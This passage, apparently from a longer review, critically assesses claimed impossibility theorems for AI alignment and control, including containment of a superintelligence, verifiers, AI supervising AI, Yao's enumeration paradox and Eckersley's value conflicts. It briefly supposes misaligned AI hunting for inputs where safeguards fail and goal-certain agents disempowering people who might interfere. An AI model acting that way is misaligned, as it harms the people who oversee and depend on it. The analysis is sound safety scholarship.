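Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey sorts impossibility results into five groups by cause. Deductive results limit what anyone can prove or compute. Indistinguishability results arise when different causes produce the same data, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about preferences. Inductive results, which include the no-free-lunch theorems, arise because limited experience fits many rules. The other two groups are intractability, where an answer exists but takes too long to find, and trade-offs between goals. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider the deductive results the most damaging for AI safety, and many of those come from Rice's theorem.

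### Rice's theorem and the calculator

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on what a program does. If two programs respond identically to every input (running forever counts as a response), either both have the property or neither does. The property must also be non-trivial, meaning some programs have it and some don't. Rice proved in 1953 that, for any such property, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. "Never harms anyone" is such a property, provided someone can define harm precisely.

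Suppose a company sells a function, `is_aligned`, that is supposed to do this. A customer can then write the following program:

```
def contrary(request):
    if is_aligned(contrary):
        cause_harm()
    else:
        return "Sorry, I can't help."
```

If the checker approves the program, the program causes harm. If the checker rejects it, the program only ever apologises, which is harmless, so the checker is wrong either way. A program can get its own code, for example by copying it from the computer's memory. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler version, which behaves like an ordinary AI on most inputs and contradicts the checker's verdict on at least one.

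The theorem has the form "for every checker there is a program", so different checkers can fail on different programs. Anyone who has the checker can also classify `contrary` correctly by running the checker on it and reversing the verdict. A sound checker will reject `contrary`, which then does nothing but output an apology, so the checker's only mistake is rejecting a harmless program.

"Always gives the right sum" is also a non-trivial property of behaviour, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it adds correctly. Yet it is easy to prove that a particular calculator does. A binary adding circuit adds numbers column by column. In each column it adds two digits and a carry, each 0 or 1, and passes a new carry to the next column. That makes eight cases, which anyone can check by hand. If the circuit gives the right digit and carry in all eight, every column receives the right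 carry from the one before, so the whole sum is right however long the numbers are. An engineer who builds calculators this way never has to judge an arbitrary program, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the engineer from proving that they add correctly.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results deny 100 per cent guarantees. The design of the adding circuit is an exception, because the proof covers every sum. But they also argue that we can't have such guarantees because we don't know the exact laws of the physical world that our machines operate in. A stray particle can flip a bit in a perfectly designed calculator, so any guarantee about the physical device can only be probabilistic, as it is for a bridge.

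*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws the stronger conclusion from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. This has some merit, but unpredictable behaviour can still stay within known limits. For example, a web browser runs whatever script a page contains, so no procedure can predict for every page whether its script will ever finish. But if the browser gives scripts no command for reading the user's files, no script can read them.

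### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume the best case, in which people have written perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language. They then ask whether a control program could let the AI act in exactly the cases where this would harm nobody.

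Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running them will harm humans. They construct a program that first runs another program, T, and then carries out a harmful action. Running T is harmless in itself because T has no access to the outside world, so harm occurs if and only if T eventually stops. A procedure that could always predict harm could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

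The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on a strict definition of containment, under which the control program must block every harmful action and allow everything else. A program that blocked every action it couldn't prove harmless would prevent all the harm, but it would also block some harmless actions. Few people would call that a failure of containment. Such a program might block so much that the AI became useless, but the proof doesn't establish how much it would block.

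The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence is also weak. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any computer, and they quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. By that standard, their argument also applies to human accountants. If an accountant promised to harm a client after finishing whatever calculation the client provided, no procedure could predict, for every possible calculation, whether the harm would ever occur. We still trust the accountants we hire because of what we know about them, even though nobody can predict the behavior of every possible accountant.

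Alfonseca and colleagues accept a similar point about software, which people use every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence that learns and adapts. The doubt is reasonable, but it comes from the AI's power and from how little people understand it, so it would be just as reasonable if Turing's theorem were false.

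To illustrate how hard prediction can be, they mention about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states. Researchers believed these programs would run forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state programs with a computer-checked proof. Still, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will run forever.

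### Building systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system rather than test for it afterwards. In their simplest design, a judge function checks each output before release, and if an output fails, the system returns a fixed harmless one instead. Suppose a network reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and the number must lie between 0 and 1. A final step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0 guarantees this for every picture, whatever the rest of the network computes.

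This works for any model that is sure to finish its calculation, but the hard part is then writing the judge. Nobody knows how to write a function that recognises harmful advice as reliably as it recognises a number above 1. AI agents also run a model in a loop that may never end, and a judge that checks one output at a time can approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. That makes its behaviour checkable in principle, though they acknowledge that it doesn't make the agent aligned.

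An AI might also rewrite itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita shows that, for some ways of rewriting programs, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety. The theorem is Rice's again, applied to the property of keeping the same safety status, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A calculator that adds a column to its own circuit every day, so that it can handle longer numbers, never stops changing, but the proof about columns certifies all its future versions at once. An AI could similarly adopt only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Such proofs might be very hard to find for an AI that does more than add, but the theorem doesn't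 rule them out, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that self-modifying systems may be safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects to having one AI supervise another, arguing that a supervisor able to check a general AI must be equally general and so needs its own supervisor. But checking something can take far less ability than finding it. For example, a short program can check every line of a proof that only a very capable AI could have discovered.

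### The enumeration paradox

Undecidability limits what people can check, but Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that machine learning can't produce a safe AI in the first place. We use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for behaving well in the real world and write them into an ordinary program. But a model learns a rule from examples, and Yao holds that the examples must cover the rule's boundaries in every context. To produce them, we would need the same complete list of rules that we can't write. Yao calls this the enumeration paradox and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

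The paradox's weak premise is that the examples must cover everything. People can recognise a cat in each of a thousand photographs without being able to define one, and a network that learns from those photographs can recognise cats in new photographs. Children learn to speak although no linguist has written down a complete grammar. If the paradox were sound, neither would be possible, and nobody could bring up a trustworthy child. If Yao answers that the paradox only rules out perfection, since networks do sometimes mistake a dog for a cat, then it leaves room for an AI as reliable as the best people, or far more so.

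A better argument is that very low error rates require very large numbers of examples. In the earlier threshold example, 106 examples were enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. By the same formula, an error of at most one in a billion takes about 5.3 billion examples. Yao makes a similar point about rare disasters, which a model must almost by definition learn about from few real cases. Simulated disasters, explanations and prior knowledge can all reduce the number of real cases the model needs, so their scarcity makes training seriously difficult without making alignment logically impossible.

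### Testing The Alignment Trap

Yao offers several theorems in support of the paradox, though for some of them the paper contains only a sketch of a proof.

The claim about verification has a full proof, which encodes logical formulas much as the NP-hardness proof for neural networks does. A policy acts safely when a formula with m variables is true and unsafely when it is false, so it is safe on every input only if the formula is true for every setting of its variables. Yao adds that verification stays hard even if we tolerate a small share of failures. According to Yao, society will tolerate only about one failure in a billion from powerful AI, which is well within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system.

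If one failure in a billion is tolerated, the proof covers only policies small enough to test completely. It requires the tolerated share of failures to be below 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of on-off inputs, because a formula that isn't always true may be false for just one of its 2ᵐ settings. One in a billion is below 1/2ᵐ only when m is at most 29. A policy with 29 on-off inputs has about 537 million possible combinations, and a computer can try them all. With 100 inputs, one in a billion is far above 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the theorem doesn't apply. If about 4.6 billion random combinations then produced no failure, we could be 99 per cent confident that fewer than one in a billion fail.

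Yao anticipates this kind of objection and replies that good average performance is not reassuring, because a capable AI with the wrong aims will look for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail. That is a good reason to care about the worst case, and human attackers will look for these inputs too. But a proof that alignment is impossible can't assume that the AI has the wrong aims, because such an AI is already misaligned.

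The claim about rule length is that safety consists of a huge number of arbitrary rules, such as laws and taboos, which nobody can compress enough to fit into a network. Yao doesn't estimate the size of the rules or of the network. A million rules of 1,000 characters each, at 8 bits per character, would take up 8 billion bits. A model with 70 billion parameters could store them almost nine times over if each parameter held a single bit. A safe AI also doesn't have to memorise every rule. Law-abiding people know very little of the law, but they can look things up, ask, or hold back when in doubt. Yao defines a policy as perfectly safe if none of its outputs does harm. A one-line program that refuses every request meets that definition, though being both safe and useful may take a lot of information.

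The gradient of a score is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the score fastest. Yao argues that in highly capable models the gradients for capability and safety generally point in opposing directions, because capability comes from smoothing over broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. Yao only sketches this argument, which is doubtful because a capable translator or tax adviser also has to know many exceptions.

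Even if the gradients oppose each other, training can usually still improve both scores. Suppose the angle between them is 120 degrees, and both scores are scaled so that their gradients are equally long. A small step that raises capability as fast as possible lowers safety at half that rate. But a step halfway between the two gradients is 60 degrees from each and raises both scores at half the maximum rate. A step that improves both scores exists at every angle except 180 degrees, where the developer has to choose between them. The argument doesn't show that training must reach that angle before the model is safe enough. The evidence Yao lists is also mixed. One study found more errors in more capable models, another found that resistance to adversarial examples levelled off with size, and a third found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks.

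Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible parameter settings, so a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being safe. In an experiment meant to support this, Yao drew 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen safety threshold of 1 per cent. If safe policies had measure zero, the chance of drawing even one would be zero. The proof wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can make any safe network unsafe. If a network refuses every request by a wide margin, and its inputs stay within fixed limits, it will still refuse after a small enough change, so a whole region of settings around it is safe.

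A related argument is that if only one of the possible functions is perfectly safe, the share of safe ones is tiny. But a tiny share doesn't by itself make a function hard to find. Addition is just one of the 2⁵⁸⁹⁸²⁴ functions that turn two eight-digit binary numbers into a nine-digit one, and engineers had no trouble finding it because they weren't choosing at random.

One of the theorems states that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can align. This is false as stated, because one technique is to replace any given policy with a program that always refuses, which is always safe by Yao's definition. The theorem would need the further condition that the technique leaves the AI useful. Even then, a developer doesn't need a technique that works on every policy, including those designed to defeat it.

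Yao ends with three options: limit what AI can do, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or find new ways to build systems that are safe by construction. The third option is close to what Melo and colleagues propose, and it would make no sense if no method could achieve alignment.

### Machinery that maintains itself

Two critics of AI development, Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, argue that even an AI built with the best intentions would eventually kill everyone. They define general AI as learning machinery that can maintain itself and make its own replacement parts without people. Parts wear out, the AI makes new ones, and learning changes its code, so its mix of components keeps changing. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that keep them running or get them copied, and these become more common without anyone having to intend it, as in evolution.

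Machines and people need different surroundings. Making chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, while human bodies survive only within a narrow range of conditions. Landry and Ellen therefore expect selection to push the Earth towards conditions that suit machines and kill us. To prevent this, the AI would have to detect the drift, predict its effects and correct them, but it can track only a tiny part of what its components do to the world. Its corrections would remove the harmful variants it noticed and leave the ones it missed. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

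Landry and Ellen ask only for a sound guarantee that the chance of extinction stays below some reasonable level, not for perfection. Their crucial premise is that control always fails against selection, however capable the AI is and whatever its goals.

One critic replied that a sufficiently intelligent aligned AI would foresee this danger and prevent it, if necessary by shutting down itself and every other AI. The critic added that it could first design a successor robust enough to keep the same aims. Ellen answered that this assumes the control that the argument is meant to rule out, and that anyone who calls such machinery safe has to prove it. That burden of proof seems right for deciding whether to build the machinery. But someone arguing that alignment is impossible has to show that no such control can exist, so the critic only has to describe a possibility that the argument hasn't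 excluded.

Controlling an outcome doesn't require tracking every effect. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without tracking individual air molecules. Ellen grants that machines can regulate temperature and pressure, but objects that our survival depends on countless other conditions. But the AI could also monitor people's health directly and reverse whatever was damaging it. This might fail if the damage was slow, hidden and irreversible, so the argument needs to show that such damage is bound to occur.

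Selection also needs variation that gets copied, and digital copying can be extremely accurate. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its code, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point. The chance that any particular two are both wrong there is one in a trillion, and there are three such pairs, so a majority vote fails about three times in a trillion. Ellen replies that such methods repair flipped bits but not flaws in what a system has learned. That is true, and an AI that freely rewrites itself may be hard to keep stable. But people could also build an AI whose most important safeguards never change.

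The human body has a similar problem. Its cells divide, vary and compete, and a cell that divides faster than its neighbours can start a cancer. Bodies usually keep this under control for decades, but not forever. The argument therefore depends on how fast the drift is, which Landry and Ellen estimate but do not derive. A constant extinction risk of one in a million per year adds up to 0.05 per cent over 500 years and to more than 99.99 per cent over ten million. Over a long enough time, any constant risk makes extinction almost certain, even a risk unrelated to AI, such as asteroids.

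If Landry and Ellen are right, an AI could want everything people want and still kill them through side effects it couldn't control. That would be a strong reason not to build self-sufficient machinery, but it wouldn't show that the AI must have the wrong aims. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that depends on people for its chips, power and repairs.

### When values conflict

Alignment may be impossible because people's values contradict each other. Most machine-learning systems pursue an objective function, which scores every outcome and therefore ranks them all. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies results from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers have proved that no ranking can satisfy certain sets of appealing principles. The simplest theorem he uses,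 by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Compared with the world before |
|---|---|---|
| A | a million people with welfare 100 | |
| B | the same million at 101, and a billion more at 1 | at least as good, because the first million gain and the added lives are worth living |
| C | 1.001 billion people at 2 | at least as good, because it is equal and most people gain |
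| D | 1.001 billion people at 3 | better, because everyone gains |

Together, these steps make D better than A. But most people believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large. If A is such a happy population, it is at least as good as D. Anyone who accepts all four comparisons therefore ranks the populations in a cycle. The figures here are only illustrative, but Arrhenius's principles guarantee that suitable ones exist.

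Eckersley argues that letting the AI learn its objective from people doesn't help. Any complete ranking it learns must violate at least one of the principles, and people who compare these worlds two at a time may well prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He thinks the problem already arises in practice, not only in philosophy or for distant superintelligences. A system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time, for example, has to weigh the length of some lives against the quality of others.

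The theorem assumes that the AI ranks every pair of outcomes, so Eckersley suggests an AI that can leave some comparisons open. He proves that it must leave at least two open in each circle. If it left open only whether A or D is better, for instance, the other three comparisons would imply that D is better. Alternatively, the AI can assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one has a probability of violation of 1/n or more.

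He concludes that AI systems in high-stakes settings should not use objective functions that rank everything, and should sometimes be uncertain about what is best. He conjectures that this would also make powerful AI safer. An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one would disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals.

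Without this distinction, the theorem would rule out trustworthy people as well. It applies to any doctor or health ministry that tries to rank all possible populations, and Eckersley extends his argument to rigid bureaucracies. The British health service already compares treatments by the years of life they add, weighted by quality, and its formula can't satisfy all of these principles either. We expect doctors to notice a hard case, ask the people affected, and avoid drastic steps, and we don't normally call them untrustworthy just because some of their moral intuitions are circular.

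An AI could do the same, although sometimes it would still have to choose. Eckersley lists several responses to incomparable options, such as doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better option, but he admits that none is ideal. If the hospital has one bed and two patients, an AI that waits for an answer is deciding to leave both without the bed in the meantime.

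## Whether failures of many methods add up to a general impossibility

Nobody has proved that every method of alignment fails. Still, behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, no fast procedure is likely to verify every network, and every early proposal for eliciting a model's knowledge met a counterexample. So many failures might add up to a general impossibility in three ways:

- Classification: somebody proves that every possible method belongs to a class that a theorem already rules out.
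- Reduction: somebody proves that any aligned system would solve a problem that is known to be impossible.
- Induction: people treat the failures as evidence. This works only if the failures were more likely to happen if alignment is impossible than if it is possible.

### Classification

Wantzel could cover every ruler-and-compass construction because the Greek rules list the permitted moves. Alignment has no such list, so anyone classifying alignment methods must first show that the classification leaves none out.

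*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* covers methods that make some of a language model's responses more likely and others less likely, but never bring a probability to zero. This class includes much of current practice. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a thousand and training makes it a billion times less likely, its probability is still 10⁻¹². The paper argues that filters with limited computing power may not catch everything that remains. In its experiments, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful responses, but the rate levelled off above zero. This is a limit on reaching exactly zero with these methods, and the paper suggests trying methods outside the class, which would change what the model can represent.

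Yampolskiy (2020) offers a more ambitious classification in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishing four types of control. When a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under explicit control stops at once, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy objects that people can give contradictory or malicious orders if they stay in control, and are powerless against the machine if they hand control over. He concludes that no option provides both control and safety.

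It isn't clear that the list is complete, because one system can mix the types. A good taxi driver, for example, follows the passenger's orders about the route, chooses a safe place to stop, and refuses to stop on the motorway. Even if the list is complete, the conclusion is about control, not alignment. Yampolskiy accepts that losing control to an AI need not be an existential risk. An AI that ran everything the way people wanted would be aligned, although people would no longer be in charge. He also requires 100 per cent safety and considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

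Physicists have also believed too early that they had considered every option. Some wondered whether quantum mechanics could be completed with hidden variables, unobserved properties that determine the result of each measurement. Several theorems seemed to rule this out in principle. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recounts that John Bell explained why the earlier theorems were far from showing this in the same paper that contains his own famous theorem.

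### Reduction

The proof that verification is NP-hard is a reduction that turns any 3SAT formula into a network. A reduction showing that alignment is impossible would have to turn some unsolvable problem, such as deciding whether any given program eventually stops, into a task that every aligned system can do.

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, so an aligned system may still be unable to do what it is asked. For example, if someone asks an aligned AI whether a program will ever stop, it can reply "I don't know."

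The reduction therefore works only if the AI is also required to be useful. Requiring it to carry out every harmless request and refuse every harmful one would be enough. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues would then apply, because an AI asked to run a program and do harm if the program stops would have to work out whether the program stops to know whether to refuse. But if the AI only has to carry out most of the requests that people actually make, it can refuse this one, and the reduction fails.

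A reduction also has to avoid proving too much. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that calling friendly AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are nice. He thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time. A successful reduction would have to use a property that a very capable AI has and a nice person lacks. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't provide one, because they apply equally to simple programs and very capable ones.

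### Combining the three results

Someone might argue that aligning an AI requires learning preferences, verifying networks and eliciting what a model knows, that each of these is impossible, and that alignment is therefore impossible.

The argument is valid, because if alignment needs all three, showing that one of them is impossible would show that alignment is impossible. But the result rules out something different from what alignment needs.

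| Supposed need | What researchers have ruled out | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences | learning them from behaviour with no assumptions about rationality | learning them with assumptions that most people accept |
| Verified networks | a fast check that is right about every network, unless P = NP | one good network that a sound verifier approves |
| Elicited knowledge | particular training strategies, each of which fails in some imaginable case | honest answers in the cases that come up |

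The three results also use different standards. The preference theorem allows unlimited data and computing time but no assumptions about the planner. The NP-hardness result concerns only computing time. The counterexamples about latent knowledge apply to strategies that must work in every possible case with little extra computing, and they don't prove that no strategy could. All three problems would look hopeless if a method had to be fast, always right and free of assumptions, but hardly anything that people rely on meets that standard.

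A design may also need only some of the three. An AI that carries out short instructions needs to know roughly what its user means, but not the user's whole reward function. An AI can be aligned even if nobody has verified it, although relying on it would be reckless. An AI that predicts only what well-informed people would conclude has little hidden knowledge to elicit. Success in one area can make up for failure in another. If people could get honest answers from a model, they could ask it which plans they would object to, so they would depend less on learned preferences and verification.

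Suppose each of the three has an independent 50 per cent chance of being achievable. If alignment needs all of them, its chance is 12.5 per cent, but if any one is enough, the chance is 87.5 per cent. The combined argument assumes that alignment needs all three. Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, is closer to the view that one is enough. He argues that people need only one working approach among many, and puts the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals, in a narrow sense, at about 80 per cent. Some designs probably need only one of the three, but an AI that runs a company for years may need them all.

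### How much evidence the failures provide

Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that no method can align an AI of some capability, and then learn that certain methods have failed. If alignment is impossible, they had to fail. If it is possible, let f be the probability that they would have failed anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that alignment is impossible is now

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f).

The starting figure is only an illustration, but the formula shows how much depends on f.

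| What failed | f | New chance of impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| methods that would almost certainly have failed anyway | 95% | 10.5% |
| methods with an even chance of all failing | 50% | 18% |
| three strong methods, each with an independent 50% chance of working | 12.5% | 47% |

Methods that assume nothing belong in the first row. A method that uses only behavioural data can't distinguish Ann from Ben whether or not alignment is possible, so even 95 per cent may be too low. Learning the preference theorem should change our estimate only if we had expected such a method to work.

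The third row applies only if experts had good reason to believe in the methods and the methods failed for separate reasons. If all three worked or failed depending on whether the same assumption was true, f would be 50 per cent and the new chance of impossibility would be 18 per cent instead of 47.

The contest for eliciting latent knowledge shows how much independence between methods matters. If each of the 197 proposals had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, f would be about 0.004 per cent, and the formula would put the probability of impossibility above 99.9 per cent. But most of the proposals belonged to a few families. If they amounted to five independent ideas, the formula would give about 13 per cent. Both figures are for the claim that no strategy can elicit latent knowledge in the worst case, and alignment may not require such a strategy.

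Perhaps failures are stronger evidence of impossibility if they continue for a long time. Yampolskiy quotes Christiano as saying that people usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence unless they lead to such a proof.

Many years of failure can also be weak evidence. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. He conjectured that a certain grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026 with an arrangement that gains about 1 per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom said that to find it, a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem,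 assume Erdős was wrong, want to move the construction into number theory, and know a rather specialised part of that field. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that belief in the conjecture had probably held people back. If hardly anyone tries the right approach, f is close to 1, however many years go by.

This wasn't an isolated case. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. According to OpenAI, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, and the results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. The model made no reported progress on the roughly 3,600 other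 problems, so people's failure to solve a problem is still some evidence that it is hard.

Experts can also be wrong about what is impossible. According to the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some positive c. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it around 25 years ago and that hundreds of studies relied on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm, which takes subexponential time and comes with a computer-checked proof. This doesn't make 3SAT easy, since a subexponential time such as 2^√n still grows faster than any fixed power of n. P may still differ from NP, but that belief is also unproven.

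The lack of a general impossibility proof is also only weak evidence that alignment is possible. Most alignment researchers are trying to solve the problem rather than prove that it has no solution, so they could easily have missed a proof if one exists.

### Which theorems get proved

Researchers can prove a theorem about a method only if they can describe the method exactly. "Find the simplest reward function that fits the behaviour" is easy to turn into mathematics. Nobody knows how to do the same for "train a model on human writing, let people correct it, inspect its internal states and withdraw it if something looks wrong". The methods with theorems against them therefore tend to be simple ones, which were also the least likely to work. Worst-case results are also easier to prove, because one contrived example can be enough.

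Brcic and Yampolskiy survey more than 40 impossibility results and say that some are too specific, or depend on unstated assumptions that limit their use. Most of the classic theorems about logic and computation have full proofs, but the claims about advanced AI more often carry a reservation. For instance, they mark Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

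A field can therefore collect many impossibility theorems while its engineers build systems that work. Lynch had found more than a hundred for distributed computing by 1989, and banks and the internet run on distributed systems. But companies have little reason to publish papers about safety methods that stop working, so counting published failures could understate the problem as well as exaggerate it.

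### Consensus among computers

Several computers that share a database have to agree whether to save a transaction. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer might stop without warning. They assume that every message eventually arrives but can take any length of time, that the computers have no synchronised clocks, and that each computer follows fixed rules without randomness. Under these conditions, the other computers can't tell whether a computer has stopped or is just very slow.

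Suppose three computers each start with a 0 or a 1, and their protocol always chooses 0 if they start with 000 and 1 if they start with 111. Changing one input at a time gives the starting points 000, 100, 110 and 111. If each starting point led to a fixed decision, the decision would have to switch at some step, say between 100 and 110. These differ only in the second computer's input. If that computer stops before sending anything, the other two have the same information in both cases and must decide the same way. This contradicts the switch, so from at least one starting point, both decisions are still possible.

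Fischer and colleagues then show that an unlucky order of messages can keep both decisions possible forever. If no order could do this, there would be some moment when a single computer's next step determined the decision. But that computer might stop at that moment, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step.

The paper says that the theorem doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice, and suggests two ways around it. One is to make assumptions about timing. For example, if every working computer replies within a second, the others can safely ignore one that has been silent for two. The other is to require only that the computers decide with probability 1, which lets them use randomness. Suppose three undecided computers each toss a coin every round and finish when all three coins match. They have a 1 in 4 chance of finishing each round, so the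 chance that they are still undecided after 50 rounds is less than one in a million. Fischer and colleagues presented their theorem in March 1983, and by August Ben-Or had presented a randomized protocol.

Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that works without clocks or randomness, as long as most of the computers are running at the start and none stops later. So the impossibility also depends on when a computer can fail.

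### Hiding how a program works

An obfuscator scrambles a program's code so that people can't understand it but the program still does the same thing. An ideal obfuscator would let people learn nothing from the code that they couldn't learn by running the program and looking at its outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program (full version published in 2010 as *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*).

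The proof builds a program that outputs a secret when given any program that does the same thing as itself. Anyone who has the scrambled version can get the secret by feeding it to itself, but someone who can only use the program through a website has no such program to feed it. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and they suggested weaker definitions that it doesn't rule out.

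One of these is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. This guarantee is weaker than a promise that the code reveals nothing beyond the outputs, but it can still hide secrets. Suppose a banking program contains a password, and another program could do the same job without revealing it. The scrambled version has to hide the password, because otherwise people could tell which program it came from.

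For years this weaker goal looked impossible too. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) recounts that Amit Sahai, who had helped prove the 2001 theorem, proposed a construction with five colleagues in 2013, and that other researchers broke it and then its successors. Boaz Barak, who had also helped prove the theorem, recalled a worry that the goal was simply impossible. When Aayush Jain gave a talk about it in 2018, an audience member said he had thought it didn't exist.

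Many of the failures had a common cause. The 2013 construction used multilinear maps, a way of calculating with hidden numbers, and every known version leaked information. In 2016 Huijia Lin found that the maps only needed to handle products of up to 30 variables, and she and others later reduced this to three. But maps for three variables were as insecure as the rest, and researchers could build secure ones only for two. They solved this by leaving some variables visible. The product xyz has three variables, but if everyone can see x, only two are hidden. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) added the last piece and proved that this kind of obfuscation exists if four assumptions about the difficulty of certain problems are true. The method was far too slow for practical use, and a quantum computer could break one of the assumptions.

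### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 25 has one (x = 3, y = 4), but 6x + 9y = 2 does not, because the left side is always a multiple of 3. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

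The proof relies on the exact definition of an algorithm that Turing and others gave in the 1930s, which fits every step-by-step procedure proposed since. Matiyasevich and the others showed how to turn any computer program into an equation that has a solution if and only if the program stops. A procedure that could tell whether each equation has a solution could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

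This is still a worst-case result. Mathematicians can settle many individual equations, and some restrictions make the problem easy. If all the numbers must be positive, as in 3x² + 5y = 100, neither x nor y can be more than 20, and a computer can try every pair. Allowing fractions as solutions may not help. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions.

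### What told the cases apart

Neither the number of failures nor expert opinion would have been a reliable guide to whether a problem could be solved. Program obfuscation had a long run of failures and many sceptics before it worked. The logician Emil Post wrote in 1944 that Hilbert's problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and he was right. But many people doubted a hypothesis of Robinson's that turned out to be the key to that proof.

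The proof that Hilbert's problem can't be solved used a definition that covered every candidate procedure and a reduction from something already known to be impossible. Hilbert asked for a procedure that is right about every equation, so a weaker one would not have answered him. But engineers who want computers to agree, or who want to hide a password, don't need everything the theorems rule out, so they could change the conditions and still get what they wanted.

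*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) compares the assumptions of an impossibility theorem to the dials of a combination lock. Its example is Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. A forest service that needs to combine rankings can drop a condition that doesn't suit its situation, look for hidden assumptions, or change its goal.

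Alignment so far looks more like consensus or obfuscation than like Hilbert's problem. It has no definition that covers every method and no reduction that covers every aligned system, and most of what people want from an AI does not require perfection. But a weaker goal is only useful if its failures are tolerable. A well-designed random protocol for consensus never makes two computers decide differently, and bad luck only makes it slower. It is also tolerable if a verifier rejects some safe networks, or if an AI asks before acting when it is unsure. A reporter that answers honestly 99 per cent of the time is much less reassuring if the other 1 per cent includes its answers about the most harmful plans.
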